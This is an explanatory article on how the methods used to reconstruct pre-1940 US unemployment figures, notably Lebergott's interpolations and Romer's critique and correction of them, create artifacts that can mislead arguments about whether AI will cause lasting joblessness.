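# How artifacts in historical labor statistics can mislead forecasts of AI's effects on employment

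## What people claim about technology and unemployment, and the figures behind it

Labor statistics measure how many people work, how many want work and what jobs they do. Economists use them to forecast how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect employment, because industrial countries have about two centuries of experience with machines that replace human labor. But the United States has counted the unemployed monthly only since 1940. Researchers reconstructed the earlier figures decades later from censuses, industry records and state reports. Their methods left artifacts, which are patterns that come from how someone collected or calculated a statistic, not from the economy. A forecaster who mistakes an artifact for a real change in the economy will base predictions about AI on that mistake.

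The central dispute concerns US unemployment before 1940. In the standard figures, the unemployment rate swings widely before the Great Depression and much less after the Second World War. The economist Christina Romer argued in *Spurious Volatility in Historical Unemployment Data* (1986) that this decline in volatility was an artifact of better data collection. Economists have not settled the dispute, which bears on one of the most common arguments about AI and jobs.

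### The claim that technology never causes lasting joblessness

Some people argue that AI is unlikely to cause lasting mass unemployment because machines have displaced workers many times without causing it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US research institute, made this case in November 2025, after several large employers said they expected to hold down headcount. ITIF wrote that earlier waves of automation disrupted many kinds of occupations but "never wiped out demand for work".

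People who disagree about much else accept some version of the claim that technology does not cause lasting unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute, which advocates stronger bargaining power for workers, finds that productivity growth has not historically coincided with higher unemployment. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (2026) that innovation has tended to support a healthy labor market in the longer run, though he expects AI to hurt some workers sooner. A May 2026 column in The Philadelphia Inquirer compared the unemployment rate of 4.3% in March 2026 with the 4.4% of March 2020 and asked where the losses were.

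Farming is the strongest example. *Is Job Disruption Historically Low in the US Economy?* (Conversable Economist, 2017) reports that about half of US workers farmed in 1870, a third early in the 20th century, and less than 3% since the mid-1980s. The commentator Polemic Paine, in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment* (2026), puts the share at nine in ten in 1790 and under 2% today. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1946 to date* allows a similar comparison without reconstructed data. In 1947, one worker in seven had a farm job and 3.9% of the labor force was unemployed. Nearly eighty years later, most of those farm jobs are gone and the unemployment rate is within half a percentage point of its 1947 level.

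ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017) concedes that new machines do not directly create as many jobs as they remove, but the economic reasoning behind the claim does not depend on their doing so. ITIF staff went through census occupations from 1850 onward, judged case by case whether technology explained each gain or loss, and found no decade in which technology directly created more jobs than it eliminated. ITIF considers this unsurprising, because a firm buys labor-saving equipment only if it saves more than it costs, and it could not save money if building the equipment took as much labor as the equipment replaced. New jobs arise because production costs fall, the savings reach people as lower prices or higher pay, and people spend the money on other goods and services, which take labor to provide. In the 1960s, when productivity and median wages both rose by more than 30%, janitors, freight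 and stock movers, house cleaners and secretaries accounted for 56% of net job creation, though none of these occupations came from a new technology.

Others put more weight on new kinds of work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *BofA throws cold water on AI apocalypse panic*, reported Bank of America's claim that 60% of today's jobs did not exist in 1940. ITIF, by contrast, holds that existing occupations supplied most of the job growth. Part of the difference may come from how ITIF counted jobs. It used a fixed list of occupations for every census, so a new specialty can be counted under an old heading.

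The reasoning also depends on total spending in the economy. The Economic Policy Institute says that expanding sectors can more than make up for lost jobs as long as that spending holds up. ITIF included the same condition in 2025, when it said that outside of a recession, the number of jobs will always equal the number of workers. This claim is weaker than it looks, because if any stretch of high unemployment counts as a recession, no unemployment figure could contradict it.

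Fears that technology will cause unemployment are old, and so are the reassurances. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2022), three economic historians, trace economists' anxieties about technology back to the late 18th century. John Maynard Keynes named the problem "technological unemployment" in 1930. The labor economist David Autor recounts in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* that the fear was strong enough in the United States by the early 1960s that President Lyndon Johnson appointed a commission on automation in 1964. Autor quotes a complaint from the period that earlier new industries had hired far more people than they put out of business, while the latest ones had few openings for the unskilled. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, but not work", a line that the BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, now cites against forecasts of AI joblessness.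 There were later scares over personal computers, offshoring and robots. The Economic Policy Institute says it could find no serious wave of worry in the mid-to-late 1990s, when the internet arrived, productivity growth jumped and unemployment fell.

### Four claims that need different evidence

"Technology never causes lasting joblessness" combines at least four statements, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

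One claim is that unemployment has no upward trend. Testing it requires a series that covers many decades and measures the same thing throughout. People often compare only two years, which is not enough. The BCG Henderson Institute, for example, finds that 2024 had 2.7 times as many jobs as 1964, lower unemployment (4% against 5.2%), and a larger share of people in the labor force. There could still have been long periods of high unemployment in between, and the Economic Policy Institute, which is on the same side of the argument about AI, says unemployment was excessively high for extended periods after 1979.

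Another claim is that rises in unemployment fade. Testing it depends less on the long-run level of unemployment than on how much of a jump remains one, three or five years later. This requires data that are at least annual and show real ups and downs. Romer accepts that the flaws in the old data may not matter for long-term trends, but she thinks they can ruin comparisons of short-term swings. So a forecaster could be right that unemployment has not drifted upward since 1900 but wrong about how quickly it used to fall back after a rise.

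National employment totals cannot show whether displaced workers find new work. Employment can recover because a younger generation takes the new jobs, while their parents never again earn what they did. Farming's share of employment took more than a century to fall from half to almost nothing, so much of the change could happen through farmers' children who never took up farming. Finding out what happened to displaced workers requires following individuals, or at least a defined group such as the British hand spinners whose work moved to the mills.

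The last claim is that occupations have changed this fast before. Checking it requires occupation counts from many censuses under comparable headings. By ITIF's counts, occupational turnover was over 50% of employment per decade between 1850 and 1870 and about 10% in the years up to 2015. ITIF notes that this measure can miss a trade that collapses and rebounds within a decade, however hard that is for its workers. How quickly a technology displaces workers also matters. Otis developed the self-service elevator in the 1920s, but the number of elevator operators kept growing, to 114,473 in 1950, and did not reach zero until about 1990. Barr warns that businesses and workers may have less time to adapt to AI than they had with earlier technologies.

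### What the unemployment rate measures

The official US definitions of employment and unemployment come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook entry, *Current Population Survey*, defines people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week, or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business or farm. People are unemployed if they had no job, could have taken one, and had made a specific effort to find one in the previous four weeks. (Workers waiting for recall from a temporary layoff need not have looked.) The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed, and the unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that is unemployed. In 1940, for example, 8.12 million people out of a labor force of 55.64 million were unemployed, a rate of 14.6%. Someone who wants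 a job but has stopped looking is counted as neither unemployed nor part of the labor force.

Before the 1930s nobody ran such a survey, and economists had not agreed on who should count as unemployed. Figures for those years come from direct counts in benchmark years, usually censuses, and from interpolation, which fills in the years between. Suppose an industry had 1 million workers in a 1900 census and 1.2 million in 1910. The simplest interpolation draws a straight line and puts 1905 at 1.1 million. A more elaborate method adjusts that line using a related series that exists for every year, such as the industry's output. If output in 1905 was 10% below its own trend, this method puts employment 10% below the line, at 990,000. It assumes that employers cut their workforce by that much, and readers can't see this assumption in the finished table.

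Stanley Lebergott, whose annual estimates became the standard pre-war series, used both kinds of interpolation and calculated unemployment by subtracting employment from the labor force. Romer therefore describes the familiar 20th-century series as "not one, but several series". The joins are easy to miss. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official table, *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1935 to date*, runs estimates for the late 1930s straight into the survey years.

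| Years | Kind of figure | Described or published by |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 to the 1930s | Lebergott's estimates: censuses as benchmarks, interpolation between them | Romer |
| 1935–1939 | Annual estimates for people aged 14 and over; 20.1% in 1935, 17.2% in 1939 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| 1940–1947 | Monthly household survey, ages 14 and over; 14.6% in 1940, 3.9% in 1947 | Bureau of Labor Statistics, Bureau of Labor Statistics |
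| 1947 onward | The same survey, ages 16 and over | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The official table gives figures for 1947 under both age limits, which shows the effect of the change in coverage. It has no such overlap between 1939 and 1940, when the method changed and the unemployment rate fell by 2.6 points. Employment in the table grew by almost 1.8 million between those years, which suggests a real recovery. But the employment figures span the same change in method, so they can't show how much of the fall in the unemployment rate came from it.

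A longer series has to combine more sources. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Historical Nonfarm Unemployment Statistics* charts unemployment from 1869 to 2015 by joining estimates by J. R. Vernon, Romer's revised series and the official survey, and it discloses this. It also leaves out farming, on the assumption, which it calls debatable, that people in the countryside could always find work as hired hands. That choice directly affects the farm example. Under today's rules, a grown son with little to do on his parents' farm counts as employed if he works 15 hours a week. The largest displacement of labor in US history therefore took place in the sector where surplus labor is least likely to be counted as unemployment.

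### Why a national rate is an indirect test of technology

Even a perfectly measured unemployment rate would not fully support the conclusion people draw from it. Economists distinguish cyclical unemployment, which rises when spending falls and recedes in the recovery, from structural unemployment, which remains when the economy is otherwise healthy. Technological unemployment is joblessness caused by labor-saving technology, and it counts as lasting when it outlives the ordinary business cycle. Most of the great swings before the war were cyclical. They followed the banking panics of 1893 and 1907, the slump of 1920–21 and the collapse after 1929. When factories rehired after the panic of 1907, that was evidence that demand for their goods had returned, but not that people replaced by machines could find other work, since most of the unemployed had not lost their jobs to machines.

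Cyclical and technological unemployment overlap, since a new technology can also cause a slump. Barr recalls that financial stress followed the expansion of the US railroads in the late 19th century, when demand fell short of investors' expectations, and he sees a similar risk if AI disappoints. Unemployment after such an investment bust is cyclical, though the technology helped cause it.

A high unemployment rate is also not enough to establish what caused it. In 1939, with unemployment estimated at 17.2%, the economist Alvin Hansen put forward a theory of long-term stagnation that rested partly on slow productivity growth, as Mokyr and colleagues describe. Nine years earlier, Keynes had written about machines that saved labor too fast. The decade's unemployment figures were not enough to establish whether the cause was too much technical progress or too little. Central bankers face the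 same difficulty now. Curran (2026), in *Cook Says Fed May Not Be Able to Counter AI-Driven Job Loss*, reports Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook's warning that rising unemployment in a productivity boom may not mean the economy has slack, the idle capacity that lower interest rates can put back to work. Barr adds that policymakers may struggle to tell structural from cyclical changes as they happen.

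A steady unemployment rate is no easier to interpret, because it can hide heavy losses in one group. Suppose a labor force of 100 million has 4 million unemployed, and an occupation of 300,000 people vanishes without any of them finding another job. If they all keep looking, the rate rises from 4.0% to 4.3%. If they all give up, they leave the labor force and the rate stays at 4.0%. The survey might not detect even the rise to 4.3%, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* gives nine chances in ten that a month's estimate of the unemployed is within about 300,000 of what a full census would find, a margin more than twice the number of elevator operators in 1950.

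Something similar may be happening with AI. In February 2026 Barr saw no substantial effect on total employment or unemployment, but cited payroll data in which early-career workers in highly exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fared worse than both their more experienced colleagues and people their own age in other fields.

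## How US unemployment before 1940 was reconstructed, and how to test the result

Stanley Lebergott, an economist at the federal Bureau of the Budget, produced the standard pre-war unemployment figures. His *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (1957) gave a figure for every year from 1900, and he revised the series in a 1964 book, *Manpower in Economic Growth*. Smiley (1983) notes that the government's compendium *Historical Statistics of the United States* took its unemployment figures from the book. Later researchers have revised the series, but papers from 2023 and 2024 still cite *Annual Estimates of Unemployment*, according to its entry in the IDEAS research database.

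Lebergott wanted figures comparable with the Current Population Survey. He estimated unemployment directly for a few benchmark years and interpolated between them using the yearly difference between his labor force and employment estimates.

### The benchmark years

Lebergott had usable census data on unemployment only for 1900, 1910 and 1930, and even these needed a lot of adjustment. The 1900 census had asked people how long they had been out of work during the previous year. Lebergott converted the answers into full-time unemployment by multiplying the number of people in each group by their average weeks without work and dividing by fifty. Ten people who had each lost ten weeks counted as two unemployed people. He excluded those who were idle because of old age, strikes, vacations or drunkenness. He then raised the total because a government survey of about 25,000 families had found more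 unemployment than the census.

The Census Bureau did not tabulate the 1910 census answers until 1948. Lebergott compared them with an Immigration Commission survey of 220,000 male wage earners, whose interviewers had to ask for an explanation of lost time or low earnings. In iron and steel, the survey implied that men were out of work for an average of 3.5 months (about 15 weeks) a year, compared with about nine weeks in the census. In cotton mills, 82 to 86% of male employees had lost no time according to the census, compared with 63% in the survey. Lebergott scaled up the census total to match the survey, which gave an unemployment rate of 5.9% for 1910.

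Lebergott set a fourth benchmark, for 1918, without any count of the unemployed. Subtracting employment from the labor force gave unreasonable results for the First World War. The National Industrial Conference Board, a business research group with its own earlier series, had arrived at minus 3.1 million unemployed for 1918. Lebergott instead gave 1918 the average of the unemployment rates for two years of the Second World War, which were 2.1% of nonfarm employees in 1943 and 2.2% in 1945. That works out at 1.4% of the labor force, one of the lowest values in the series. The series therefore uses no direct count of unemployment between 1910 and 1930.

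### The labor force between censuses

To estimate the labor force, Lebergott divided the population into 36 groups by sex, six age bands starting at age 10, and whether people were native-born white, foreign-born white or black. He calculated each group's participation rate, the share of its members in the labor force, for each census year. He assumed the rate changed in a straight line between censuses, and multiplied each year's rate by the group's estimated population that year. If 30% of a group were in the labor force in 1900 and 40% in 1910, this method gives a rate of 38% for 1908, with no adjustment for that year's deep recession.

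Interpolating between censuses spreads an error in one census to the years on both sides of it. The economic historian Susan Carter explains in *Labor Force* (2003) that special instructions to census takers in 1910 led them to record many more women and children as workers. The official participation rate of black women rose from 43.7% in 1900 to 58.1% in 1910, then fell to 42.9% in 1920. Straight-line interpolation would produce a ten-year rise and a ten-year fall that came mostly from the instructions. Lebergott adjusted his rates for the 1910 overcount, but anyone who interpolates between the official figures will reproduce the error.

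A straight line between two censuses also misses how the labor force changes with the business cycle, and no adjustment of the benchmarks can fix this. The labor force is procyclical, meaning that it shrinks in slumps, when some people give up looking for work or put off starting, and grows in booms, when they come back. In a slump, the straight line still includes people who have given up, and because they have no job, subtracting employment from the labor force counts them as unemployed.

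### Employment that follows output

Lebergott estimated employment industry by industry, using whatever annual records he could find. He used the number of births to estimate the number of untrained nurses, the number of life insurance policies for insurance workers, and an inventory of musical instruments for musicians. In trade, one of the largest sectors, he used the physical output of goods, so his estimate of drug store employment, for example, follows the output of drugs. For construction, he used the production of building materials up to 1920 and the value of new construction, adjusted for price changes, after that.

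Lebergott's manufacturing estimates rely on output for some years and on data from selected states for others. Between 1909 and 1919, he made employment follow the output of finished goods and construction materials. For 1899–1909, he used factory employment in the five largest manufacturing states. For the 1920s, he adopted a series by Solomon Fabricant, who had also used a sample of states to fill the gaps between censuses.

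Romer gives the usual formula for interpolating by output between two benchmarks ten years apart. Here E is employment in the industry, Y is its output, t is the number of years since the earlier benchmark, and ln is the natural logarithm:

ln E(t) = (1 − t/10) · ln E(0) + (t/10) · ln E(10) + [ln Y(t) − (1 − t/10) · ln Y(0) − (t/10) · ln Y(10)]

The terms before the square brackets describe employment growing at a steady percentage rate from one benchmark to the next. The brackets add the percentage gap between output and its own steady growth path. In the benchmark years this gap is zero, so the formula gives the census count. Romer applied the formula to manufacturing for 1909–1919 and came within 0.2% of Lebergott's figures.

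But employers do not hire and fire in proportion to output. When sales drop, they tend to keep some workers they don't currently need and shorten the hours of others. When sales recover, they get more work from their existing staff before hiring. Employment therefore moves less than output over the business cycle, at least in the post-war data.

Lebergott acknowledged that employment in key industries would "tend to reflect changes in production because of the method of estimate", and he relied on frequent benchmarks to keep the estimates in line. Factory censuses came every five years before World War I and every two years afterward. They keep the long-run trend right but may miss a slump that starts and ends between two censuses. Martin Gainsbrugh of the National Industrial Conference Board raised the same problem in a published comment on the paper. When output changes, he asked, "how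 much of it is subsumed in hours, and how much in employment?" He thought the new series was better than any before it, including his own organization's, but called the historical figures "blunt instruments" for the kind of analysis people would want to do with them.

The choice of annual indicator also matters. The Conference Board estimated that unemployment rose by 4.2 million between 1920 and 1921, while Lebergott estimated a rise of 3.3 million, a difference of about two percent of the labor force. Much of the gap came from trade. The Conference Board had tied employment in shops to an index of dollar sales, which collapsed in 1921 along with prices. Lebergott used the physical volume of goods, which hardly changed.

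### A slump under the old method

Unemployment is a small difference between two large numbers, so a modest error in either one has a large effect on the estimated unemployment rate. If the labor force is 100 and trend employment is 95, the normal unemployment rate is 5%. Suppose output then falls 5% below its trend. Under the old method, employment also falls by 5%, to 90.25, while the labor force stays at 100 because the method assumes it follows a straight line. The estimated unemployment rate is therefore 9.75%.

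Now suppose employers cut their workforce by half the percentage by which output falls, and a few people stop looking for work. Employment falls by 2.5%, to 92.6, and the labor force slips to 99.5. That leaves 6.9 people unemployed, a rate of 6.9%. For the same fall in output, the old method makes the rise in unemployment two and a half times as large.

A boom produces the opposite error:

| | Employment, old method | Unemployment rate, old method | Employment, half response | Unemployment rate, half response |
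|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 5% above trend | 99.75 | 0.25% | 97.4 | 3.1% |
| Output at trend | 95 | 5% | 95 | 5% |
| Output 5% below trend | 90.25 | 9.75% | 92.6 | 6.9% |

In the half-response boom, the labor force rises to 100.5. From boom to slump, unemployment rises by 9.5 points under the old method and by 3.8 points in the half-response case. If the boom were slightly stronger, a compiler using the old method would calculate a negative number of unemployed people.

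These numbers are invented, but the half response is close to what economists observed after the war. They measure this response with the Okun coefficient, the change in the unemployment rate that goes with a one percent change in output. Romer, like many authors, quotes the inverse. She put the post-war value at one percentage point of unemployment for every 2.5 or 3% of output, which is a coefficient of 0.33 to 0.4. The half-response example implies 0.38, and the old method implies 0.95. Lebergott's actual series lies in between, since he tied only part of employment to output. An economist who uses it to estimate how strongly unemployment responded to output before 1930 will therefore partly be measuring Lebergott's assumption. This could matter for an AI forecast that derives employment from a scenario for output.

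Dezhbakhsh and Levy (2026) seem to contradict this account. In *Interpolation and Prewar-Postwar Output Volatility and Shock-Persistence Debate*, they prove for several standard models that straight-line interpolation makes a series less volatile. In the simplest case, a quantity changes by a random amount each year, but a compiler observes it only every tenth year. Interpolation spreads the sum of the ten changes evenly over the decade, so large and small changes average out and the standard deviation of the yearly change falls to about a third of its true size. Dezhbakhsh and Levy name Lebergott's participation rates as an example of the practice and dispute Romer's view that interpolation made the old unemployment figures too volatile.

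Dezhbakhsh and Levy's proof that linear interpolation smooths a series holds for the interpolated series itself. Unemployment is the difference between two series, and smoothing one of them can make the difference more volatile. In the half-response case, the true labor force moves between 99.5 and 100.5. Replacing it with a flat 100 makes it smoother, as the proof predicts, but widens the range of unemployment from 3.1–6.9% to 2.6–7.4%. This happens because the true labor force moves in the same direction as employment, which offsets part of the change in unemployment, and a flat labor force removes that offset. The proof does not apply to industries whose employment Lebergott tied to output, because those estimates don't follow a straight line between benchmarks.

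### Rebuilding modern data with the old method

No one can now survey the households of 1908, so Romer could not measure these errors directly. Instead, she applied Lebergott's methods to the years after 1947, for which good unemployment data exist. She worked as if the monthly survey had never existed, to produce post-war data "as bad as the prewar series". Comparing these rebuilt figures with the official ones for the same years shows how the method affects the data. The rebuilt figures can also be compared with Lebergott's prewar figures, since both were estimated by the same method.

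To estimate the labor force, Romer took participation rates from the Current Population Survey at ten-year intervals and drew straight lines between them, ignoring the survey's figures for the years in between. She used 16 groups by age and sex instead of Lebergott's 36 because the survey did not report the labor force by race until 1954. On later data, which allowed both versions, the two estimates almost always differed by less than 0.1% of the labor force.

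For employment, she re-estimated only construction, manufacturing and trade, making each follow a Federal Reserve index of industrial production. She used benchmarks every ten years for construction and trade and every five years for manufacturing. For all other industries she kept the true employment figures, on the generous assumption that Lebergott had estimated them perfectly. The rebuilt data therefore contain only errors that she was reasonably sure were also in the original.

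The choice of benchmark years could have influenced the result, since a census taken in an unusual year can distort a whole decade. Romer therefore repeated the exercise five times. She first assumed that censuses took place in 1948, 1958, 1968 and 1978, then moved them all one year later each time, ending with 1952, 1962, 1972 and 1982.

Official unemployment rose from 3.5% in 1969 to 8.5% in 1975, or about 5 points. In the rebuilt series with benchmarks in 1950, 1960, 1970 and 1980, it rose from 1.6% to 10.2%, or 8.6 points. Another rebuilt series puts unemployment at 0.8% in 1952, when the survey figure was 3.0%.

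### How much of the pre-war volatility remains

Romer measured volatility in several ways. The standard deviation shows how far unemployment typically was from its average. The average swing is the average rise in unemployment from a low to the next high, excluding rises of less than one percentage point. The standard deviation of the yearly change shows how abruptly unemployment moved from one year to the next.

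| Measure, in percentage points | Lebergott, 1900–1930 | Official, 1948–1982 | Rebuilt post-war series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.38 | 1.58 | 1.90–2.48 |
| Average swing | 4.16 | 2.65 | 4.30–4.82 |
| Standard deviation of the yearly change | 2.86 | 1.22 | 2.11–2.19 |

Lebergott's pre-war figures have a standard deviation 50% higher than that of the official post-war figures, and their swings are more than 50% larger. Most of that difference disappears when the rebuilt post-war figures replace the official ones. The rebuilt figures have a standard deviation only about 10% below Lebergott's on average, and their swings are slightly larger than his.

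The yearly changes are an exception. In the rebuilt series they average about 2.15 points, well below Lebergott's 2.86. The official figures suggest that year-to-year movements shrank by more than half, and the rebuilt ones suggest a fall of about a quarter. Even with both periods measured the same way, then, unemployment jumped around more from year to year before 1930. (Romer also found that rises in unemployment faded faster before the war, though how much faster depended heavily on the benchmark years.)

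Thirty years contain few business cycles, so the averages support only limited conclusions. Lebergott's average swing of 4.16 points comes from just seven rises in unemployment. The largest, from 1918 to 1921, was over ten points, and without it the average would be 3.1. Lebergott also borrowed his figure for 1918, the start of that rise, from the Second World War. The part of the rise from 1920 to 1921 has better support. Reports that the economist Willford King collected from a large sample of employers imply that employment fell by 3.2 million between those years, close to Lebergott's rise of 3.3 million in unemployment. The two figures are not fully independent, because Lebergott used King's survey to check his factory employment for the same years. Still, their agreement suggests that the old method was not badly wrong about the worst slump before the Depression.

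Romer concluded from the comparison that the business cycle of 1900–1930 was no more severe than that of 1948–1982, but the comparison alone does not establish this. The rebuilt series exaggerate post-war unemployment because post-war employers held on to workers in slumps. If employers in 1908 dismissed workers in proportion to output, Lebergott's method would have been about right for its own period, and pre-war unemployment would have been as volatile as he thought. Economists have argued about whether employers did so, and about the corrected pre-war figures that Romer later produced.

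### Where the extra volatility comes from

Two of Lebergott's shortcuts could be responsible: he estimated the labor force with straight lines and employment from output. To separate their effects, Romer calculated unemployment first from the estimated labor force and true employment, and then from the true labor force and estimated employment.

With benchmarks starting in 1950, the official average swing is 2.50 points. Estimating only the labor force raises it to 3.09, and estimating only employment raises it to 4.04. Estimating both raises it to 4.53, so the combined increase is almost the sum of the two separate increases. In all five series, employment accounts for about 70% of the exaggeration and the labor force for the rest.

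Earlier critics, such as the economist Robert Coen, had concentrated on the labor force estimates, but on these figures most of the excess volatility before 1930 comes from the employment estimates. Switching to the share of the population with a job therefore doesn't solve the problem. Some economists prefer that ratio because it doesn't require deciding who is looking for work, but it still depends on the employment estimates.

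Romer checked whether the result depended on her own choices. These are the main checks:

- **The oil shocks of the 1970s.** The post-war period might look volatile only because of them. Before 1974, the official average swing was 2.23 points and the rebuilt swings were between 3.91 and 4.25, still close to Lebergott's 4.16. The standard deviation is less clear-cut: 1.66 to 2.19 in the rebuilt series, against 1.10 in the official figures and 2.38 in Lebergott's.
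- **The output measures.** Romer tried other indicators for 1960–1980, including retail sales, the value of new construction and each sector's contribution to gross national product. The alternatives gave standard deviations between 1.87 and 2.09. The true figure was 1.34.
- **Manufacturing.** This was the roughest part of the reconstruction, so Romer put the true factory employment back in. Only about a third of the employment error went away.

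The check on output measures also covers Lebergott's use of state employment, rather than output, for much of the manufacturing record in the original series. Romer imitated this with the seven largest manufacturing states of 1967 and got a standard deviation of 1.94, about the same as with output. She explained that big industrial states have more heavy industry and more union members than the country as a whole, and that employment there follows output more closely. A sample of real employment records can therefore produce nearly the same artifact as a formula based on output.

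The sectors Romer re-estimated, construction, manufacturing and trade, made up 47% of employment in 1972 but only about 37% in 1910. The rebuilt data therefore have a larger share of workers whose employment follows production, which by itself would make them more volatile than a strict copy of the old method. But Lebergott also used output in some industries that Romer left at their true values, such as transportation and banking. This difference works in the opposite direction, and Romer did not measure the net effect. The rebuilt standard deviations therefore match Lebergott's less exactly than they appear to, though it would take a large correction to reduce the volatility of the rebuilt series to that of the official ones.

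### Testing other reconstructed series

The same test works on any historical series if two things are available: a description of how the compiler built it, and a later period with good data. The steps are:

1. Find out which years have direct counts and what the compiler used to fill in the others.
2. Apply that method to the later period, using only the kind of information the compiler had.
3. Repeat it with different benchmark years and different annual indicators.
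4. Calculate the statistic that the forecast depends on, from both the rebuilt data and the good data. The difference is the artifact.
5. Compare the old series with the rebuilt one, and leave the good data out of that comparison.
6. Put the true figures back one component at a time to find out where the error comes from.

The fourth step has to use the right statistic, because one method can distort different statistics by very different amounts. In Romer's data, the artifact accounts for all of the apparent decline in average swings, about 70% of the decline in the standard deviation, and a little under 60% of the decline in year-to-year changes. Someone who needs to know how fast unemployment can rise in a single year would be wrong to discard the pre-war record because of the result for average swings.

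The fault also differs between series, and in industrial production it had nothing to do with hiring. Romer (1986), in *Is the Stabilization of the Postwar Economy a Figment of the Data?*, ran the test on industrial production for 1866–1914 and 1947–1982. Less than half of the apparent stabilization remained when she treated both periods alike. The early production indexes exaggerated volatility because they gave too much weight to materials and half-finished goods, whose output is more volatile than that of industry as a whole.

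No version of the test can find mistakes in the benchmarks. Romer took Lebergott's adjusted census figures and the old output data as correct. If Lebergott raised the 1910 unemployment count by too much, the estimated level of unemployment is wrong for years on either side of 1910, and rebuilding post-war data from accurate benchmarks would not reveal the error. Finding it requires other evidence from the period, such as the Immigration Commission's survey or King's reports from employers.

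Researchers can test a new historical series before anyone relies on it by comparing it with official figures for years when both exist. Official monthly unemployment rates for US states begin only in 1976. Fieldhouse, Munro and colleagues extended the record back to 1947 in *The Emergence of a Uniform Business Cycle in the United States* (2024), using unemployment insurance claims and typing in about 36,000 monthly figures from old government reports. They divided claims by the sum of claims and nonfarm employment, then used the years since 1976 to estimate how this rate relates to the official one in each state. Over those years, the fitted rates had an average correlation of 0.91 with the official rates, ranging from 0.80 in Nebraska and New Mexico to 0.98 in Indiana.

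The match with official state rates is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Fieldhouse and colleagues point out, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also uses insurance claims to calculate those rates. Their better check compares the claims-based rates with household survey data for the larger states from 1962 to 1975, years they did not use to fit the model. The claims-based rates followed the survey data quite well too.

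Fieldhouse and colleagues also warn that the level of their simpler, unfitted series drifts relative to the official national rate, although the two have the same peaks and troughs. Claims leave out people who have used up their benefits or never qualified, so the claims-based rate is normally lower than the official one. The gap narrows back toward the 1940s, partly because the calculation leaves farm workers out of employment and there were many more of them then. Researchers studying recessions can remove this drift, but anyone using the series to measure the long-run level of unemployment would mistake part of the decline of farming for a change in joblessness. Lebergott's figures have the opposite weakness, because the censuses hold their long-run level roughly in place but the swings between censuses are doubtful.

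## Whether the pre-war figures can be corrected with post-war relationships

For the years after 1948, Romer had both the official unemployment rate and the rate that Lebergott's methods would have given, so she could see how the errors in his methods varied from year to year. She used that pattern to correct his figures for 1890–1930, producing an alternative called the Romer series here. The correction is valid only if employers and workers responded to slumps before 1930 much as they did after 1948, and Romer called this "a risky step".

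### How the correction works

In the rebuilt post-war data, the error grew as unemployment moved away from its trend, which Romer represented with a straight line between the rates in benchmark years. When the rebuilt rate was well above or below the line, it was usually too far from it. She estimated from all five rebuilt series that roughly half of the gap between the rebuilt rate and the line was error. The error also depended on the previous year's error and, because employers adjust their workforce late, on the previous year's gap. With all three terms, her equation explained about 86% of the variation in the errors.

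For the pre-war years, the formula is:

R(t) = L(t) − 0.484 · g(t) + 0.458 · g(t−1) − 0.749 · [L(t−1) − R(t−1)]

Here L is Lebergott's unemployment rate, R is the corrected rate, and g is the gap between Lebergott's rate and the straight line from one census year to the next. Romer took Lebergott's rates for census years as correct and restarted the calculation after each census year. She did this even for 1920, when the census did not count the unemployed.

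In 1921, for example, the line from 5.16% in 1920 to 8.94% in 1930 is at 5.54%, and Lebergott's rate of 11.72% is 6.18 points higher. Multiplying this gap by 0.484 gives an estimated error of 2.99 points and a corrected rate of 8.73%. The other two terms, which are for the previous year, are zero because 1920 is a census year. For 1922 they are not zero, and the corrected rate is 6.93%, slightly above Lebergott's 6.73%.

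| | Lebergott | Romer |
|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 18.4% | 12.3% |
| 1899 | 6.5% | 8.7% |
| 1908 | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| 1918 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| 1921 | 11.7% | 8.7% |
| 1926 | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| Average, 1900–1930 | 4.84% | 5.26% |
| Standard deviation, 1900–1930 | 2.38 points | about 1.4 points |

The average for 1900–1930 rises by only 0.4 points, while the standard deviation falls by about 40%. Both averages are slightly below the official average for 1948–1982, which was 5.41%. Either series can therefore be used to argue that unemployment had not drifted far upward by then, but the two give very different estimates of how high it rose in a slump.

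### Where the corrected figures are weakest

More than half of the increase in the average comes from the 1920s. The 1930 census was taken in the first full year of the Depression, so the line between the 1920 and 1930 census rates climbs steeply and reaches 7.4% in 1926. Lebergott's rate for that boom year is 1.8%, nearly six points below the line, so the formula raises it to 4.0%. If the line stayed flat at the 1920 rate, the formula would give 3.3% for 1926, and the average for 1923–1929 would be 4.1% instead of 4.8%. Lebergott's average for those years is 3.3%.

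One reason to use the sloping line is that a compiler who works back from a census taken in a slump, assuming that jobs rise and fall as much as output, will overstate employment in the boom before it. But the factory figures for the 1920s were checked against a census every two years, while Romer estimated her formula from data with factory benchmarks every five, so the formula probably overcorrects that decade. Romer remarked that in the new data the 1920s look no more prosperous than the rest of the early 1900s. That impression depends partly on the 1930 census.

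Lebergott borrowed the 1918 figure from the Second World War, but the formula still adds two points to it, as if it contained an interpolation error.

Romer considered her figures for the 1890s "much more dubious" than the later ones, partly because Lebergott had used a slightly different method for that decade. Weir (1986), in *The Reliability of Historical Macroeconomic Data for Comparing Cyclical Stability*, explains that Lebergott made his estimates of employment in the whole economy follow an index of factory employment. Weir adds that Lebergott never gave these estimates much credence, though the standard reference works printed them. Romer's formula describes the errors of a different method, so it can't be relied on to remove the errors in the 1890s estimates.

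The correction still greatly changes the picture of the 1890s. Romer wrote that the depression of that decade now looked more like the recession of 1982 than like the Great Depression. But her corrected unemployment rate stays above 11% from 1894 to 1898, which is worse than the official rate of 9.7% for 1982. Sutch, in *Business Fluctuations and Cycles*, calls the depression of the 1890s the only one to rival the 1930s in both severity and length. The original and corrected series are both compatible with a very long slump, but they differ by six percentage points on unemployment in its worst year.

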